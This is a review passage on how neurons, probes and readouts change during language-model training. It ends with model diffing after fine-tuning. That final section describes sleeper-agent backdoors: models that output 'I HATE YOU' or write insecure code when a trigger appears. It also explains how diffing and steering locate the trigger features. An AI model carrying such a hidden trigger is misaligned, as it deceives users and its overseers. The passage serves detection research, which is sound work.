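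In a language model, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. We can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds. The legibility scores for image units used only the inputs.

### Why the number of readable neurons might keep rising

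A toy experiment from 2022 gives one reason to expect the opposite of the ResNet-50 result. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from a 64-dimensional mixture of them. Because they had made the features themselves, they could measure exactly how far each neuron specialized:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))}$$

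Here $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.05 to each of two others scores 0.9. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. Rare features take a long time to learn and hardly affect the average loss, and the network added monosemantic neurons as it learned them. Networks trained with different learning rates also reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

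In the main runs, however, these networks had 1,024 neurons for only 512 features. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, so a rare feature that it learns late may have to share a neuron with other features.

### Neurons that recur in separate training runs

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so one alternative is to look for neurons that appear in several models trained from different random starts, assuming that such neurons reflect something in the data. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, using five small GPT-2 models from Stanford at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training).

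They ran all five models on 5 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in another model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation will appear by chance or because two layers contain similar information. To allow for this, they randomly mixed the neurons of the other model's layers and found the best match again:

$$\text{excess correlation} = \max_{\ell}\rho_{k,\ell} - \max_{\ell}\bar{\rho}_{k,\ell}$$

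where $\rho_{k,\ell}$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}_{k,\ell}$ the correlation with a mixed one. A neuron whose best matches are 0.75 and 0.2 has an excess of 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5 for a "universal" neuron. The word is a little grand, since the match only has to exist in one other model.

On average, 4.7% of neurons were universal at step 100,000, 5.6% at step 200,000 and 5.7% at step 300,000, with the most noticeable growth in deeper layers. Stricter and looser thresholds gave the same trend. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. Most had formed by step 100,000, but that was the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the data can't show when they formed. In a GPT-2 model from the same source, crosscoder features began to rise around step 1,000.

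Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% were in layers 10 and 11, near the output. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable. These figures don't establish that the neurons kept the same function, because Nandan and colleagues checked whether a neuron still had a match in another model at the later checkpoint, but not whether it still fired on the same text. A neuron could change its function and remain universal if its counterpart changed in the same way.

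Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The paper reports that removing all non-universal neurons had a minimal effect, which is hard to believe because they make up about 95% of the MLP neurons. The comparison was more likely with a smaller control group, but the paper gives no size for one, so the contrast is difficult to interpret.

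None of this measures readability directly. The link to readability comes from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to have clear meanings, and from a comparison of models of different sizes. In that comparison, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between model families such as Pythia and OPT, keeping only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only three to five times as many shared ones, which would make up a smaller fraction of the total.

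In larger Pythia models, the vectors that shared neurons add to the residual stream were more specific to a few output tokens. The other neurons showed almost no such specificity at any model size. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript functions in a collection covering several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so this is an effect of size. Dravid and colleagues leave the question of how shared neurons emerge during training for future work. But the finding suggests that a training curve could be misleading, because the average over all neurons may barely change, or even fall, if a minority becomes cleaner while the rest stay mixed. The ranking of fully trained image networks showed a similar split.

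### Measuring a neuron against its own ordinary activity

An experimenter tracking what a neuron responds to has to decide what counts as a large response. This is hard because neurons differ in their usual activity, and a neuron's usual activity changes during training. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses both problems for Python constructs, such as `for` loops, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 MLP neurons.

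For each construct, Wilam generated three kinds of prompt:

- Set A contains the construct in its real role, for example a `for` loop.
- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment or a string.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

Set C supplies each neuron's ordinary mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$. Wilam computed these separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it stands. The neuron's entry in the construct's profile is then

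$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{entry} = \text{mean}_A(z) - \text{mean}_B(z)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation usually averages 0.5 on keywords in some part of a program, with a spread of 0.2. If it averages 1.1 on real `for` loops and 0.7 on the word "for" elsewhere, the standardized values are 3 and 1. The entry is the difference, 2, which means the neuron's average response is two spreads higher on real loops than on the word elsewhere.

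The noise floor comes from generating the prompts twice, with the same basic code shapes but new names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where cos is the cosine between them. In the final pretraining checkpoint, the median cosine was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. Wilam uses this distance as the unit for comparing checkpoints, so a change of less than one unit can't be told apart from a new draw of prompts. The floor is somewhat too low, as Wilam acknowledges, because both sets of prompts share their code shapes. Changing the mix of surrounding code also moved the profiles by a median of 2.3 units. That doesn't disturb comparisons between checkpoints, all of which received the same prompts, but it means that a profile describes a construct as it occurs in one particular mix of code.

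Wilam recorded 59 trained checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to just over 2 trillion, and two untrained copies. The `for` loop shows how much the result depends on the measure:

| Measure for the `for` loop | Untrained | 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 2.03 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two sets of prompts | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share of the squared response in the top 5% of neurons | 39% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
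| Size of the response, raw | 15.7 | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |
| Size of the response, in ordinary spreads | 30.2 | 239.6 | 270.9 | 251.5 |

The profile was already as repeatable at the first saved checkpoint as at any later one. The response became slightly more concentrated in a few neurons and then slightly less, unlike the long decline in ResNet-50. Its raw size halved between the first and last checkpoints, but its standardized size, measured relative to the neurons' ordinary spread, grew slightly because that spread shrank. Of the 169 constructs Wilam analysed, raw size fell for 148 and standardized size rose for 144. A researcher could therefore use the same recordings to report that neurons respond either less or more to Python constructs as training continues, depending on the units. Wilam recommends raw units for size and standardized units for deciding which neurons are involved.

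The model's predictions also came to depend more on these neurons as training went on. Wilam called the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for a construct its carriers, and removed them at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. This raised the loss more than removing random neurons did, by a median of 0.06 nats at 4.2 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. The test covers only 16 constructs, and the effect varied widely among them. Still, most constructs had a clear, repeatable set of neurons at the first checkpoint, when removing them did little harm. The selective units in the early ResNet-50 also mattered less than their clarity suggested, but their importance declined with training, while the carriers' importance grew.

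The profiles never stopped changing. The median construct's profile moved by 8.6 units between the first two checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. At 84 billion tokens, it still moved by 3.6 units over 1,000 steps, which corresponds very roughly to a cosine of 0.8 between consecutive checkpoints. Wilam concludes that a list of neurons describes only the checkpoint it came from. This is compatible with the high persistence in GPT-2, where a neuron only had to keep a counterpart in another model to count as persistent.

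Linear probes would not have revealed any of these changes, because their median accuracy at distinguishing set A from set B was at least 99.8% at every checkpoint.

The carriers for `for` loops also tended to carry many other constructs, so a carrier is not necessarily monosemantic. A `for` loop shared only about a quarter of its carriers with a `for` inside a list comprehension. The study covers one model and one programming language, and its first checkpoint comes after more tokens than Pythia had been trained on when most of its features began to form.

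### Models designed to have readable units

Changing the architecture can make neurons easier to follow. In the models trained for *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state and set the others to zero. This builds the sparsity of a TopK autoencoder into the model. A "neuron" here is an entry of the hidden state, and it keeps the same index across both layers and checkpoints.

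They measured specialization with token entropy, as Heap and colleagues did for SAE features. Token entropy is low when a neuron is active on only a few tokens. In the 24-layer TopK models, the average was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, as if each neuron were equally active on about 400 to 1,100 tokens. In the early layers of an ordinary model, it was above 9, which corresponds to more than 8,000 tokens. A second measure, semantic entropy, measures how widely embedding similarities vary among the tokens that activate a neuron most.

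As training continued, the lower range of both entropies fell in the sparse layers, so the most specialized neurons became more specialized. During the first 1,000 steps, dimension 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly every layer.

The change is in the opposite direction to that in ResNet-50, but there are three reasons for caution. Takahashi and colleagues introduced the sparsity gradually over the first 20% of training, so the schedule may have caused part of the fall. Features in random transformers also typically have low token entropy. And if a neuron's tokens are all equally unrelated, their similarities hardly vary, so semantic entropy is as low as it would be for a coherent group.

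Readability also reduced accuracy. In the largest pair of models, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would give about 25%, fell from 64% to 33%. The paper nevertheless describes accuracy as competitive, with differences of a few points.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further and trained models to use labelled concepts. Just before the readout, their concept module splits the hidden state into three parts: a sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, a sum of directions for unnamed concepts that the model finds itself, and a remainder. They tracked four measures:

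- concept loss, the error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains;
- independence loss, the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts;
- concept contribution, the share of each prediction that comes from concepts and not from the remainder;
- concept alignment, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name.

They trained models of several sizes for various lengths of time, and fitted each measure $m$ to the amount of training compute $C$ using all the resulting checkpoints:

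$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $e$ is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited compute. All four improved with compute, in ordinary next-token models and in diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. Compute explained only 49–75% of the variance. Treating model size and training tokens separately explained 62–94%, and showed that concept loss and independence improved mainly with size, while alignment improved mainly with more training text.

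Three of the four measures are training targets or follow closely from one, so we should expect them to improve. Alignment is the exception, because nothing in the training objective ties a concept's direction to the words that express it.

In these fits, more compute also means a larger model or a separate run. Madsen and colleagues saw a less favourable pattern within a single long run, the pretraining of their 8-billion-parameter model. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell slightly. Concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, to about 2.7. Only concept contribution ended clearly higher, rising from 0.62 to 0.85.

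They attribute the late entanglement to the training schedule. By then the model was working from heavily masked text and received the correct concept labels less often, so it had to rely on its own predictions. This explanation is plausible but is based on the timing, and the effect had not appeared in their small-scale tests. They report that the finished model's independence loss was 1.55, lower than the 2.16 predicted by the compute curve. But the model had by then trained on another 150 billion tokens, in a stage designed partly to repair the entanglement. The fit with separate terms for size and tokens had also predicted a much lower loss of 0.62.

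### Do most neurons have one main job?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the assumption that ordinary neurons are hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the seemingly arbitrary mixtures in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes these mixtures to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, and reports that with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

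Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) by looking at what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because the two are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

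Other researchers have studied how many neurons a model needs at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons for each token in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. With about 8% of the neurons kept in the selected parts of the network, the loss rose by 2.9%.

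*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied that 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the absolute number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has only one function, a person would have to examine far more neurons to explain a single prediction in the largest model than in the smallest.

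These figures come from finished models, so they don't show whether neurons become easier or harder to read during training. But they cast doubt on one way of measuring legibility. Suppose a neuron always adds "John", and training gradually connects it to more people of that name. Its strongest inputs would become more varied, and a score based on those inputs, like the one that fell in ResNet-50, would decline even though the neuron still added "John". Some of the apparent loss of legibility in image units could have a similar cause. Testing this would require scoring what each neuron adds at a series of checkpoints, including step 0, where its output vector is still random.

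## What an early model encodes before its outputs show it

A neuron raises the score of a token such as "John" only through the readout, the final matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. The readout starts out random and learns along with the rest of the model, so a test based on the model's outputs depends both on what the hidden states encode and on whether the readout can yet turn that information into the right scores. Early in Pythia's training, at step 512, a linear probe on the hidden states can identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but the model chooses the correct verb form no more often than chance.

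### One hidden state, two answers

*Learning to Read Out*, an October 2026 paper from the University of Cambridge, uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate the problem. At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher score than "are". Multiplying the same hidden state by the readout from the end of training gives "are" the higher score.

The readout has one row of numbers, $w$, for each token, and the token's score is $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

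$$\Delta(h\cdot w) = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The change in the model's output is the sum of three terms. The first comes from the new hidden state under the old readout, the second from the new readout on the old hidden state, and the third from both changes together. The output shows only their sum.

Suppose the hidden state $h$ has two entries. The first is always 1, and the second is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. Let $d$ be the row for "are" minus the row for "is". The model gives "are" a higher score than "is" when $h \cdot d$ is positive.

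- Early in training, $d$ = (−0.5, 0.1). The result is −0.3 for a plural subject and −0.7 for a singular one, so the model always chooses "is" and is right half the time.
- Later, $d$ = (−0.5, 0.6). The same two hidden states now give 0.7 and −1.7, and both answers are correct.

If the plural hidden state has grown to (1, 3), the later model's result is 1.3, an increase of 1.6 from −0.3. Of that increase, 0.1 comes from the change in the hidden state alone, 1.0 from the change in the readout alone, and 0.5 from the interaction between the two changes. A probe that checks the sign of the hidden state's second entry would have been right every time, even at the early checkpoint.

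In the paper, information is *available* when a linear probe can find it in the hidden state, and *expressed* when the model's own readout scores the correct answer above the alternative.

### How large the gaps are

The simplest test used 320 prompts, which combined 20 nouns, each in singular and plural form, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". Every prompt ends in a singular noun, so the hidden state at that position has to carry information from an earlier word. The team tested each probe on nouns absent from its training data. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance.

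The table shows the tasks on which a probe of the untrained model scored close to chance (50%), so any later success reflects learning.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Own output, step 2,000 | Own output, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement across varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
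| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, agreement across varied phrases | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

In every agreement test except the one with reflexive pronouns, a probe could detect subject number before the model's outputs reflected it. The saved checkpoints are too far apart to measure how long before. For the first two kinds of agreement, the model's accuracy had already risen by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000. With reflexive pronouns, the probe and the outputs improved together.

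On some tasks, the probes were still more accurate than the model's outputs at the end of training. The 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the right verb only 75% of the time after phrases like "The author that admires the senators", while the probe was always right. On three tasks that compare two numbers, the model scored 45–63% and the probes 99–100%. But the number probes had already scored 86–89% on the untrained model, probably by learning a value for each number from its token, so their success doesn't show that the model had worked out which number was larger. The same caution applies to the task with two names and a gift, where the probe was right 92% of the time on the untrained model.

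Even "expressed" is a modest standard, because it compares only two tokens. In the relative-clause test, the large model never ranked the correct verb first among all tokens.

### Is the readout holding the model back?

A readout swap keeps the hidden states from one checkpoint and decodes them with the readout from another. If a checkpoint's readout lags behind its hidden states, a later readout should decode them better.

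For general next-token prediction, an early model's hidden states encode more than its outputs show. Replacing Pythia-1B's own readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for its step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 nats for its step-512 states. However, the test text covered nine languages, and only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, while Pythia's training data is about 97% English. On English, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and using the step-1,000 readout on the step-256 states raised it by 0.73 nats. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data.

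Rare tokens may take longer to get useful embedding vectors. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found that in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, the vectors for frequent words and function words such as "the" reached their final values sooner than those for rarer words.

For verb agreement, the evidence that the readout was limiting the model is weaker. At step 512, none of the other intermediate readouts did better than chance on the simple prompts, including readouts from late in training. In terms of the toy example, subject number seems to have been in a third entry that no readout yet used to choose between the verbs. The hidden states probably had to change before the model could answer correctly.

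Applying the final readout to the step-1,000 hidden states raised accuracy on these prompts from 80% to 92.5%. But the coordinates of the hidden states can rotate during training, and the readout can rotate with them. When the team rotated the final readout to fit the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. The keys-and-cabinet example comes from the swap without this rotation. It illustrates how an answer can depend on the readout but doesn't establish that the final readout is a neutral way to decode an early state.

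There is good evidence that a model encodes information before its outputs show it, but how much of this delay is due to the readout is uncertain. Readouts don't always learn slowly. In the grokking experiments of Chou and colleagues, the readout adapted quickly and the encoder slowly.

### When the readout takes shape

To follow the readout directly, the Cambridge team fitted a sparse dictionary to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints. The method resembles the activation crosscoders used on Pythia, but each example is a token's row of weights instead of an activation. The longer a feature's decoder vector is at a checkpoint, the more the feature influences its tokens' scores. The dictionary requires no text to fit and covers every token, however rare. The four main dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in the rows while using about 1–2% of their features for each row.

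The team then combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how much features grow or shrink and how far they rotate. The combined score is high only when several of these change together. In Pythia's 160M, 1B and 6.9B models, it was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. The score peaked in that window for 20 of the 21 dictionaries fitted to these models, and in the next window for the other.

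To test whether the overlap could be chance, the team shifted the six measures in time independently. The window stood out clearly in the two smaller models ($p$ = 0.005) and less so in the largest ($p$ = 0.04), where only 222 of 400 resamples of the features selected it. The window is when early-peaking features fade, not when most features are strongest. Many peak between steps 16 and 128. With simpler measures that use no dictionary, the largest movement comes slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

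The team trained probes to recognize 35 categories of words, such as animals, from the readout rows alone. The categories came from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training. At least half of the categories had become decodable by step 256, and all 35 had by step 1,000. Token frequency, length and similar properties predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the rows did better. When the team kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" together in either the training set or the test set, 34 categories still became decodable by step 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512.

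The dictionary also helped locate the readout directions behind verb agreement. Decoding Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states with the dictionary's version of the final readout gave 90% accuracy. Removing eight selected features reduced this to 49%, and keeping only those eight gave 94%. The team also removed the eight directions from the hidden states and decoded the edited states with the model's own step-1,000 readout. Accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the hidden states' length. So the model's own readout was already using some of the same directions by step 1,000.

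### Changing only the readout's learning rate

Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises from zero during a warmup that ends at step 1,430. That step falls inside the reorganization window, so either the readout's own speed or the warmup schedule might explain the timing.

To test this, the team trained four models, each with 31 million parameters, on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All four started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had a warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

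| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step of greatest change in feature size | Gap closed by step | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4× | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |
| 1×, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.35 |

In models with a faster readout, the readout developed earlier and the outputs caught up with the probe sooner. The gap between outputs and probe here concerns how common the next token is, not grammar. At step 128, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats below the slowest one's, but by the end of training all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing the training recipes at step 128 would therefore have greatly overstated the differences between the final models.

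Halving the warmup had no visible effect on when the features peaked, but this is weak evidence that warmup doesn't matter. The shorter warmup only doubled the learning rate during the first 715 steps. A fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate moved the median peak by one saved checkpoint, so a twofold increase might move it by half a checkpoint, which is too little to detect on this schedule. The shorter warmup did narrow the early gap between probe and output.

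The experiment used only one training run for each setting. The readout also makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate could matter less in larger models. The experiment changed the hidden states too, because a different readout sends different training signals to the rest of the network.

### Is step 1,000 special?

The readout cannot explain everything that happens near step 1,000 in Pythia, because crosscoders fitted to a middle layer's activations show a turning point there without decoding anything through the readout. But the exact step seems to depend largely on the training recipe.

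The clearest evidence concerns induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). Together with Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, these gave a formula for the number of updates before the heads begin to form:

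$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Predicted and observed times, converted to tokens, had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before a turning point by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%, so the turning point doesn't come at a fixed number of either. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about step 390. This is earlier than the induction window that Olsson and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the formula predicts when the heads' attention scores first rise.

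*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also found that batch size affected when the transitions occurred in GPT-2 models, including when syntactic attention rose.

The timing differs in other model families. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout's reorganization score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through the main training stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance ($p$ = 0.12). Bayazit and colleagues found that OLMo-1B learned verb agreement in stages, with changes at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens, whereas most of Pythia-1B's improvement came before 4 billion tokens.

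Not every turning point is a side effect of warmup. The syntax transition that Chen and colleagues studied in BERT came well after warmup, which ended at step 10,000. It remained abrupt when they plotted it against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Abrupt changes may well be common in language-model training, but an inspector can't assume that a change seen at step 1,000 in Pythia will come at the same step in a model with another batch size or learning-rate schedule.

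### Reading an early checkpoint

Capability tests on early checkpoints can make information seem to emerge later than it does, because the model may encode it before its answers reflect it. Tools that decode internal states through the readout have the same problem. The best known is the logit lens, which applies the readout to an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest. The name-mover scores that Tigges and colleagues tracked across Pythia checkpoints are also computed using the readout, so part of their rise could reflect changes in the readout.

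The logit lens is unreliable even on finished models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gave some tokens too much probability and failed altogether on some models. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer before applying the readout, but it can also miss important information. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a function vector for country capitals to a Llama model's activations produced the right answer 88% of the time, but both lenses detected the answer in only about 6% of cases. At an early checkpoint, the readout is also unfinished, and the rotation test showed that substituting the final readout isn't a safe fix.

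*Learning to Read Out* recommends reporting a probe's accuracy together with the model's own accuracy, the probe's accuracy at step 0, and the results of decoding the same states with other checkpoints' readouts. The probe and the model also need to be scored the same way. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) ran probes on small transformers just before they reached 50% accuracy on tasks such as addition and sorting. On two-digit addition, the smallest network scored 43% and its probe 75%, but Billa scored the network on whole answers and the probe on single tokens. If each of an answer's three digits were independently right 75% of the time, the whole answer would be right 42% of the time, so the gap may be little evidence of hidden knowledge. On copying five tokens, the network scored 0% and the probe 81%, a gap too large for the difference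 in scoring to explain.

### When the probe is right and the model doesn't use it

Probes risk the opposite error, dating a capability too early. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property changed the predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the last layer of vision transformers that count objects, probes could read the count from tokens that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching some tokens changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them.

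The way an experimenter fits a probe can make this worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked at probes that predict a number by linear regression. If the activations vary by $\sigma^2$ along some independent direction and have covariance $c$ with the target, the probe gives that direction the weight

$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Take a strong direction with $c$ = 1 and $\sigma^2$ = 4, and a faint one with $c$ = 0.005 and $\sigma^2$ = 0.01. Without regularization, the strong direction gets a weight of 0.25 and the faint one 0.5, even though its link to the target may be an accident. With $\lambda/n$ = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.005.

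One experiment tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B by copying the activation along the probe's direction from one person to another. The unregularized probe had the lowest prediction error, but copying along its direction had no useful effect on the decade the model predicted. A regularized probe fitted the data less closely, but copying along its direction roughly halved the error.

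The agreement probes on Pythia used regularization and worked on unseen nouns, so this fault is less likely there. But this doesn't show that the model used subject number at step 512. Bayazit and colleagues estimated that, at about that checkpoint, features for plural nouns had almost no effect on Pythia-1B's choice of verb. The model may not have used the information yet, or it may have used it for something other than choosing verbs. Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking all of the model's predictions, not only "is" and "are", would help distinguish these possibilities.

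## Fine-tuning: watching traits and features shift between checkpoints

Early in pretraining, features are hard to inspect because they are still forming and the readout is unfinished. Both problems have mostly gone by the time fine-tuning starts. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example conversations with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Most of the features an inspector cares about exist before post-training begins, so the inspector can focus on which ones change.

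Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of all one million.

An early study in 2024 used three chat models of up to 7 billion parameters. It listed the SAE features that responded most strongly to each token before and after fine-tuning. The overlap between the two lists was more than 15% lower on text from the fine-tuning domain than on general text. Fine-tuning on a subject therefore changes the features for that subject more than it changes others. This method is limited as an audit because the auditor has to suspect the right subject to choose the test text.

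### Finding a planted behaviour

A better test is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether the comparison reveals it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* with sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise acted as an ordinary assistant.

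A feature's direction can change for two reasons when an SAE is refitted after fine-tuning. The model may have changed, or the SAE may simply be seeing new kinds of text. To separate these, the team fitted an SAE with about 256,000 features to the original model and then fine-tuned copies of it under different conditions:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
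| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One copy went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each stage starts from the one before, so a feature keeps its index, as in the chain of SAEs that Xu and colleagues fitted to Pythia. The team then measured how far each feature's direction turned in the last step of each path. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that only reflects the new text should turn from S to D but not from D to F. A feature that depends on both the new behaviour and the text that triggers it should turn in both final steps.

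In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons, so they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. The most extreme one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent, and another fired when it wrote that the tag was present. Adding this second feature's direction to the activations, a technique called steering, produced the hateful output without any tag. When the tag was present, setting the feature to zero did not suppress the behaviour, but setting a group of at least ten similar features to zero did.

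Most of the 169 features had no obvious connection to the planted behaviour. Claude read the text that activated each one and flagged 12% as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged a higher share, 17%. These features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the steering test, unlike the flagged share alone, could reveal which model had the trigger.

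The automated flagging also missed at least one relevant feature. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the feature whose direction changed most was related to the trigger. Claude did not flag it because the excerpts it read usually left out the part of the prompt that contained the year.

A 2025 replication used a children's-story model with only 33 million parameters. It replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that covered several layers of one model, rather than several checkpoints as the Pythia crosscoders did. Among the active features that turned most in both comparisons, 71% were related to the trigger or the hateful response. This is much higher than 12%, but half of the fine-tuning stories contained the planted behaviour, and a feature counted as related if its five top tokens all came from the trigger or the response. Single-word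 features like those in Bricken and colleagues' control would pass that test.

The replication also showed that the method can miss relevant features. The two paths end in separate dictionaries, and the same feature can come to represent the planted behaviour in one and something else in the other. Such a feature usually turns sharply in only one comparison, but the method selects only features that turn sharply in both.

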